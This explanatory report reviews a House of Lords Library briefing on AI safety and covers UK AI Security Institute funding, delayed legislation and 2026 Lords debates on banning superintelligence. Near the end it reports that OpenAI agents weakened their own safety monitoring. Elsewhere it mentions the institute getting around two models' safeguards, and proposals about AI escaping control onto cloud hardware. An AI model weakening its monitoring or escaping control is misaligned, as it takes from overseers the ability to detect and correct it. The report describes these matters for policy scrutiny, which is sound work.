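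The Library also told peers about an independent plan for AI that the government had commissioned. The plan recommended that ministers "continue to support and grow" the institute so that it could maintain and expand its research. The government agreed in January 2025 and added that it intended to give the institute a legal basis in an Act of Parliament.

The Library gave no budget figure, so peers could not judge whether the government was keeping its promise to support growth. Several sums were already public. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee put government funding for the institute at £400 million "to the end of the decade", on a page published with the report on large language models (UK Parliament, 2024). That was the Conservative government's commitment, and the committee did not break it down by year.

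Labour's plans are more precise. The Spending Review of June 2025 set aside £240 million for the institute, out of £2 billion for the AI plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. In October, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2025) gave the annual figures as £66 million in the financial year 2025/26 and £60 million in each of the four years to 2029/30, and described all its figures as a guide. The £240 million covers only the four years from 2026/27.

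Adding the £66 million gives £306 million over five years. That is consistent with the older £400 million figure if the institute and its predecessor cost about £94 million before April 2025, so the difference between the totals is not by itself evidence of a cut. However, annual funding falls by about 9% between the first year and the second, before inflation. DSIT said the money would "maintain current operations", although nine months earlier the government had accepted a recommendation to expand them.

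Other published figures measure different things. The AI Security Institute's website gives its funding as £66 million "per financial year", but in DSIT's plan that figure applies only to 2025/26. The website also mentions priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing, which is not part of the institute's budget. The AI minister Kanishka Narayan told MPs in March 2026 that the institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside research on making AI behave as intended, will distribute up to £27 million (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Some of that money comes from other funders. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts OpenAI's share at £5.6 million, so a company whose models the institute tests is helping to pay for its research programme.

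The latest funding figure is from 24 October 2026, well after the briefing. In HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), ministers announced an additional £120 million for the institute to test new systems, do research and develop technical standards. They gave this as a total rather than an annual amount, so it cannot be added directly to the £60 million a year that DSIT had planned. It equals two years of that budget.

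### The delayed law and the outside proposals

A year after the government promised to put the institute on a statutory footing, it had not published a bill to do so. Such a bill would prevent a minister alone from abolishing the institute, but would not necessarily let the institute demand access to a model. In October 2025 a peer asked whether ministers planned to give the institute binding regulatory functions. In her answer for the government, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Baroness Lloyd of Effra restated the institute's research remit, said that existing regulators should deal with most AI systems at the point of use, and offered no new powers.

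The Library traced the delays to the wider legislation that Labour had promised in its 2024 manifesto and the King's Speech. In March 2025 Feryal Clark was still refining the proposals and expected to consult "in due course". The Guardian reported in June that ministers had dropped a short bill in favour of a more comprehensive one in the next session of Parliament. On 3 December Liz Kendall, who had succeeded Kyle, told the Commons science committee that she was thinking about "specific areas where we may need to act" rather than one all-encompassing bill.

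Kendall's remarks do not fit the plan the Guardian had described, but the Library reported both without noting the conflict. It could also have mentioned what ministers had told the Lords. Lord Vallance gave the clearest account of the bill's scope in April, when he said it would look at artificial general intelligence and "new, cutting-edge AI" and leave the rest to existing regulators, according to Parallel Parliament's *AI*.

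By 17 November ministers would commit to even less. Lord Holmes of Richmond, whose own bill had failed, asked when the consultation and the bill would appear. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025) records Baroness Lloyd's reply that she could not confirm the timing. Lord Holmes complained that the last government's policy had been "wait and see" and that this one's was the same. Baroness Jones of Whitchurch, who had promised the House a law as a minister in 2024, asked whether the government was testing its defences against misuse of AI and would use the lessons in any future law. In reply, Baroness Lloyd cited the institute, which had tested more than 30 frontier models.

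The Library ended its account with proposals from four outside organisations. The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted a law requiring tests before developers release general-purpose models and giving regulators powers to intervene when a model poses serious risks. ControlAI, a campaign group supported by more than 100 parliamentarians, called for a ban on developing superintelligent AI.

The government had itself commissioned the third set, on how to prepare for an emergency, from the research organisation RAND. RAND recommended that governments and developers agree on a definition of loss of control and on criteria for detecting it. It also recommended that developers have plans to escalate and contain an incident, and that governments consider requiring developers to report incidents.

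The Center for AI Safety, which hosted the 2023 statement on extinction, advised against using autonomous AI in critical infrastructure such as energy and water. It wanted countries to agree on matching off switches, and cloud companies to be legally liable for AI systems that escape control and run on their hardware.

All four organisations wanted more done about the risk. The Library gave a good account of what advocates of regulation wanted, but included nobody who thought new rules unnecessary or harmful. In 2023 it had presented BCS's objections alongside the open letter calling for a pause. It could have included an opposing view this time too, since Lord Ranger of Northwood had praised the UK's flexible approach at the November question and cited an analysis that blamed the EU's AI Act for a 20% fall in the formation of AI businesses.

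## What peers said in 2026 and what has changed since the briefing

### The debate of 8 January

Lord Fairfax opened by calling superintelligence the most pressing issue facing humanity. He thought companies might build it by 2030, and cited an estimate by the head of Anthropic, an American AI company, that AI had a 10% to 25% chance of destroying humanity. According to Hansard (2026), he asked ministers to recognise publicly that superintelligence threatens human extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in the UK, and to champion an international agreement to prohibit it. He feared they had only about five years to act.

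Lord Fairfax thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare the speech, and two of his three demands were close to the ban it was campaigning for. Baroness Ritchie of Downpatrick, for Labour, also credited ControlAI's advisers, whose briefings had led her to understand that no technical solution was in sight. Only Viscount Camrose mentioned the Library. Arguing for an agreed international definition of AGI, he said the Library's "very helpful notes" had needed to include one. The January briefing defines AI and superintelligent AI, but not AGI. Camrose may have been thinking of the 2023 briefing, which defines AGI and which the Library had linked to.

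No speaker repeated the Library's statement that experts agreed AI could not yet undermine human control. Most of Lord Fairfax's supporters relied on warnings, some of them old, from scientists and company heads. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative, said experts had "recently" signed a statement on extinction that Lord Fairfax had quoted to the House in July 2023.

Lord Goldsmith thought governments could enforce a prohibition by monitoring and controlling the hardware and data centres that AI development depends on. The most advanced AI needs state-of-the-art chips, which manufacturers can make only with scarce specialised machines, and developers install those chips in very large data centres. He also asked whether data centres should have emergency shutdown mechanisms, as nuclear power plants do.

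Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, for the Greens, was sceptical that AI would soon reach human-level intelligence, and cited experts who doubt that large language models will ever do so without a physical body. She worried more that public services would come to depend on AI that stops working when the power or the data connection fails, and gave the example of a power cut that had hit 45,000 households in Berlin that week. Baroness Kidron also saw a danger in depending on American suppliers whose systems the state can neither inspect nor abandon. She asked for the institute to have more autonomy and power.

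Peers of all parties approved of the institute, though Lord Clement-Jones thought the change of name had muddled two distinct concepts. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, a Conservative, had the more substantial reservation that the institute studies what models can do but nobody was asking what they should do. She wanted an inquiry like the one the philosopher Mary Warnock led on human embryology from 1982 to 1984. Warnock proposed a ban on experiments on embryos beyond 14 days at a time when scientists could keep one alive for only a couple of days, and the rule has lasted 40 years.

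Peers hardly mentioned the summits. Lord Colgrain, a Conservative, praised Bletchley and gave the number of countries as 28, rather than the Library's mistaken 30. Nobody mentioned Seoul or Paris. The minister, Lord Leong, said the UK was preparing for a fourth summit, in Delhi that February.

Lord Leong neither accepted nor rejected Lord Fairfax's three demands. He cited the institute's tests and repeated the government's position that existing regulators should deal with most AI at the point of use. Lord Clement-Jones interrupted to ask whether this gave a "free pass" to the developers of general AI. Lord Leong replied that the government was still consulting people in the field about the level at which to regulate, and that he personally thought covering everything in one bill would be very difficult. But Labour had promised rules for only a handful of companies, so this difficulty does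 not explain the delay.

### The argument over a moratorium

Two weeks later Baroness Ritchie asked for a timetable for legislation on superintelligence, and Lord Leong again pointed to existing regulators (Hansard, 2026). On 26 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a former Labour minister, asked how the government planned to regulate the development of superintelligence. Baroness Lloyd of Effra answered that people still disagreed about what it was and whether anyone could achieve it. When Lord Clement-Jones complained that ministers had not even published a consultation, she promised to update peers "should and when" they did (Hansard, 2026), although Feryal Clark had spoken of the consultation as a certainty ten months earlier.

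Lord Hunt got a fuller debate on 29 January, on a question about an international moratorium on superintelligent AI. He, too, thanked ControlAI for its support. He argued that companies race because each fears its competitors, so none will slow down alone. He also argued that no country, including the United States and China, has an interest in losing control of its own military systems or infrastructure. He responded to those who thought a treaty unrealistic by pointing out that governments had agreed on nuclear disarmament measures during the Cold War and later on a ban on chemical weapons. He also reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said the previous week that he would advocate a pause if other companies and countries joined in (Hansard, 2026).

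The Bishop of Hereford and Lord Strasburger agreed that a moratorium was the only safe course. So did Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, who had also received help from ControlAI. Lord Clement-Jones cited the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, as a precedent and said that every country had signed it within two years. Universal ratification took until 2009, so the precedent is weaker than he suggested. He also told the House that sixty countries had signed the Paris declaration, but the correct number is 58.

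Baroness Neville-Jones, a Conservative, thought a moratorium "highly desirable" but not currently achievable. She said that while President Trump was in office, the United States would not regulate AI development and would probably obstruct anyone who tried. She wanted the UK to act alone by requiring researchers to tell the government what they were working on and companies to report and audit their use of AI.

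This is a more serious objection than Lord Markham's. Speaking for the Conservatives, he feared that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first while the West held back, because such work is much easier to hide than a nuclear programme. But he was attacking a "one-sided moratorium", and Lord Hunt had asked for an international one. Lord Goldsmith's point about chips and data centres also suggests that the most advanced development would be fairly hard to hide, at least while it needs so much specialised hardware.

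Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, had discussed a moratorium with colleagues at the AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute and concluded that nobody could enforce one. He thought general AI was still at the lowest of the five levels on Google DeepMind's scale, and that the approaching second level was a more urgent concern than superintelligence, the fifth. He wanted the government to consult on putting the AI Security Institute on a statutory footing and requiring companies to give it access to their models. Lord Patel, another crossbencher, also expected moratoriums to fail and preferred national rules made in cooperation with other countries.

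Baroness Lloyd did not say whether the government supported a moratorium, which was the question on the order paper. She spoke instead about existing regulators, the institute's research on how AI might evade human control, and an international network on AI evaluation that the institute had coordinated since December.

Toby Young, who sits as the Conservative Lord Young of Acton, thought the exchange of 26 January was futile. In his column about it for The Spectator Australia, *Can superintelligent AI be regulated?* (2026), he said his colleagues had "Caligula syndrome", after the Roman emperor who declared war on the sea. He wrote that the UK had allocated about £2 billion over four years to its AI plan, while China had reportedly invested $48 billion in a single year. He did not believe Britain, China and the United States could stop superintelligence even if they worked together.

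Young may be right that Britain cannot stop it, but peers also wanted the government to test models sold in the UK and to start negotiations, and a medium-sized country can do both. Young himself liked Baroness Harding's proposal for an inquiry and nominated the philosopher Nick Bostrom to chair it.

Ministers were more willing to discuss when superintelligence might arrive. On 3 February Lord Leong told Baroness Berger, a Labour peer, that some experts believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030. She thanked him for indicating that superintelligence "is expected to emerge" within a couple of years, though he had not said this. Lord Ranger, by contrast, said most experts expected it between 2040 and 2045, "if at all" (Hansard, 2026).

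### The King's Speech and the debate of 4 June

The King's Speech of May 2026 contained no AI bill. Ministers instead announced a "regulating for growth" bill, which would let businesses test new products and technologies, including AI, in controlled settings that the government oversees ("sandboxes"). Lord Clement-Jones warned that successful trials could lead ministers to set aside existing law permanently.

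Lord Holmes returned to the subject on 4 June with a question for short debate on the case for a cross-sector AI law. Peers had a new House of Lords Library briefing for the debate, *AI regulation in the UK*. He complained again of automated decisions that deprive people of jobs, and he wanted legal principles that apply in every sector. Lord Watson of Invergowrie, a Labour peer who had joined ControlAI's campaign, asked why the government had dropped its promise of binding rules for the most powerful models.

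According to Hansard (2026), Lord Tarassenko had tried to introduce a private member's bill to make the institute an independent statutory body, but it had not come up in the ballot that allocates time for these bills. The institute was still a unit of the technology department, DSIT, and he warned that a future government could repurpose it or close it overnight. The institute had been the only government body outside the United States with access to Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful Anthropic model then open only to selected partners.

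Lord Young drew the opposite lesson from Mythos. He said Anthropic had submitted the model for testing without any law requiring it, so companies already have a commercial reason to take safety seriously. He argued that more rules would favour the large firms that can afford compliance departments. However, he now wanted a transnational framework, preferably developed with the United States. Anthropic's cooperation is good evidence that voluntary testing can work, but as Lord Watson argued, it gives no assurance that a less scrupulous developer would do the same.

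Lord Rees of Ludlow, the astronomer, worried less about a superintelligence takeover than about the breakdown or sabotage of connected networks such as electricity grids. Baroness Harding opposed hurried legislation and asked again for a Warnock-style commission.

After Baroness Lloyd's reply, Lord Harper, a Conservative, pointed out that she had not explained why the government had changed its approach. She answered that AI is a general-purpose technology and that existing regulators understand their own sectors. Both points were already true in 2024, when Labour promised the law, so they do not by themselves explain the change. The next day, according to Parallel Parliament, the Archbishop of Canterbury opened a separate debate on AI's effects on human relationships and society.

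### Questions on security, global governance and legislation

By June the United States had begun to intervene in AI development. Baroness Alexander of Cleveden, a Labour peer, told the House on 4 June that the Trump administration had just ordered companies to submit new frontier models for review, though Lord Taylor of Warwick understood the scheme to be voluntary. On 16 June another peer said that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to cut off foreign access to two models, Mythos and Fable. The minister replied that both models were now unavailable everywhere, including in the United States, according to *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications* (2026) on Westminster Brief, another website that republishes parliamentary records. Baroness Neville-Jones had therefore underestimated how willing the US government was to control AI, but it had acted alone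 and for its own security, which is very different from joining a moratorium.

In the same exchange, a peer said that the institute had found ways around the two models' safeguards before their launch, including some that might yield instructions for making dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had released the models "regardless". The peer asked for a statutory power to delay or prevent such launches. The minister did not dispute the account. She said that the institute had tested the models and that the government had advised companies on their defences, then repeated that sector regulators were best placed to deal with the risks.

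A week later Lord Clement-Jones asked when the UK would ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which it had signed nearly two years before. Baroness Lloyd gave no date. Lord Brooke of Alverthorpe, a Labour peer, doubted that international agreements were possible without China and the United States, and thought the Americans would rather lead the world than accept common rules. Westminster Brief records that Baroness Lloyd replied by talking about British investment in AI and did not address his point about China and the United States.

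On 16 July a peer reminded ministers that the institute could not compel companies to engage with it, and asked when regulation would come. The minister answered, "We will legislate where we need to," according to Westminster Brief.

### The institute's move to the Cabinet Office

Five days later Andy Burnham's new government announced that it would abolish DSIT and move the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister, as reported in MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* (2026). Ministers said in *Machinery of Government changes* that they wanted AI strategy and the civil service's use of AI at the centre of government. They gave no separate reason for moving the institute, which mainly tests AI for danger. The institute now describes itself as part of the Cabinet Office.

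Peers put an urgent question about the changes. Lord Tarassenko expected the reorganisation to take twelve months, which he called "an eternity in AI" and equated to three generations of frontier models. He asked ministers to make sure the institute kept up its momentum. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham's AI plans*, the minister, Ruth Anderson, replied that Kanishka Narayan would now attend cabinet as AI minister. In *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, a comment for the Institute for Government, Dunlop was less reassured because Narayan's responsibilities would be split between two departments.

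The institute still has no statutory footing. The prime minister could move it by rearranging departments, so its future depends on whoever is in office, as Lord Tarassenko warned. The Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee considered the institute's powers in November. Its *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in the UK's arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, of mandatory incident reporting and of a power to stop dangerous AI.

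### The autumn campaign for a ban

The Library counted more than 100 parliamentary supporters of ControlAI's campaign in January. By July there were more than 125, according to *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026). On 8 September the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill in the Commons to prohibit anyone from developing, deploying or operating superintelligent AI. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including Lord Goldsmith and Baroness Foster, wrote to Burnham asking him to support the bill and to use the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek an international agreement. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that the government did not think the bill was the right approach. MPs were due to debate the bill on 13 November.

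Lord Goldsmith also asked in writing what discussions ministers were having with other governments about regulating superintelligence. Lord Wood of Anfield replied on 28 September, in an answer published on the UK Parliament website. He described the institute's exchanges with its foreign counterparts on capabilities and risks but mentioned no talks about common rules.

### What has dated in the January briefing

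The House of Lords Library told peers that the government intended to introduce AI safety legislation, and cited a Guardian report that a comprehensive bill would come in the next session of Parliament. That session began in May without such a bill. The Library also wrote that DSIT intended to make the institute a statutory body. DSIT is being broken up, and ministers did not repeat the commitment when peers raised the institute's lack of powers on 16 June and 16 July.

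The briefing's account of the science is also dated. The second edition of its main source, the International AI Safety Report, came out on 3 February 2026, less than four weeks after the debate. Lord Tarassenko told the House that one of the report's key findings was that general-purpose AI was improving faster than anticipated. In October 2026, ABC News reported that OpenAI had disclosed cases of its agents weakening their own safety monitoring, which makes it harder to repeat the briefing's statement that experts agreed AI could not undermine human control at the time.

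The Lords Library's explanation of how people might lose control of AI remains useful, and the UK still has no general AI law. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a more recent introduction from the House of Commons Library, covers the possible harms of AI and how governments are responding. It also notes continuing disagreement about what the risks are and how likely they are.
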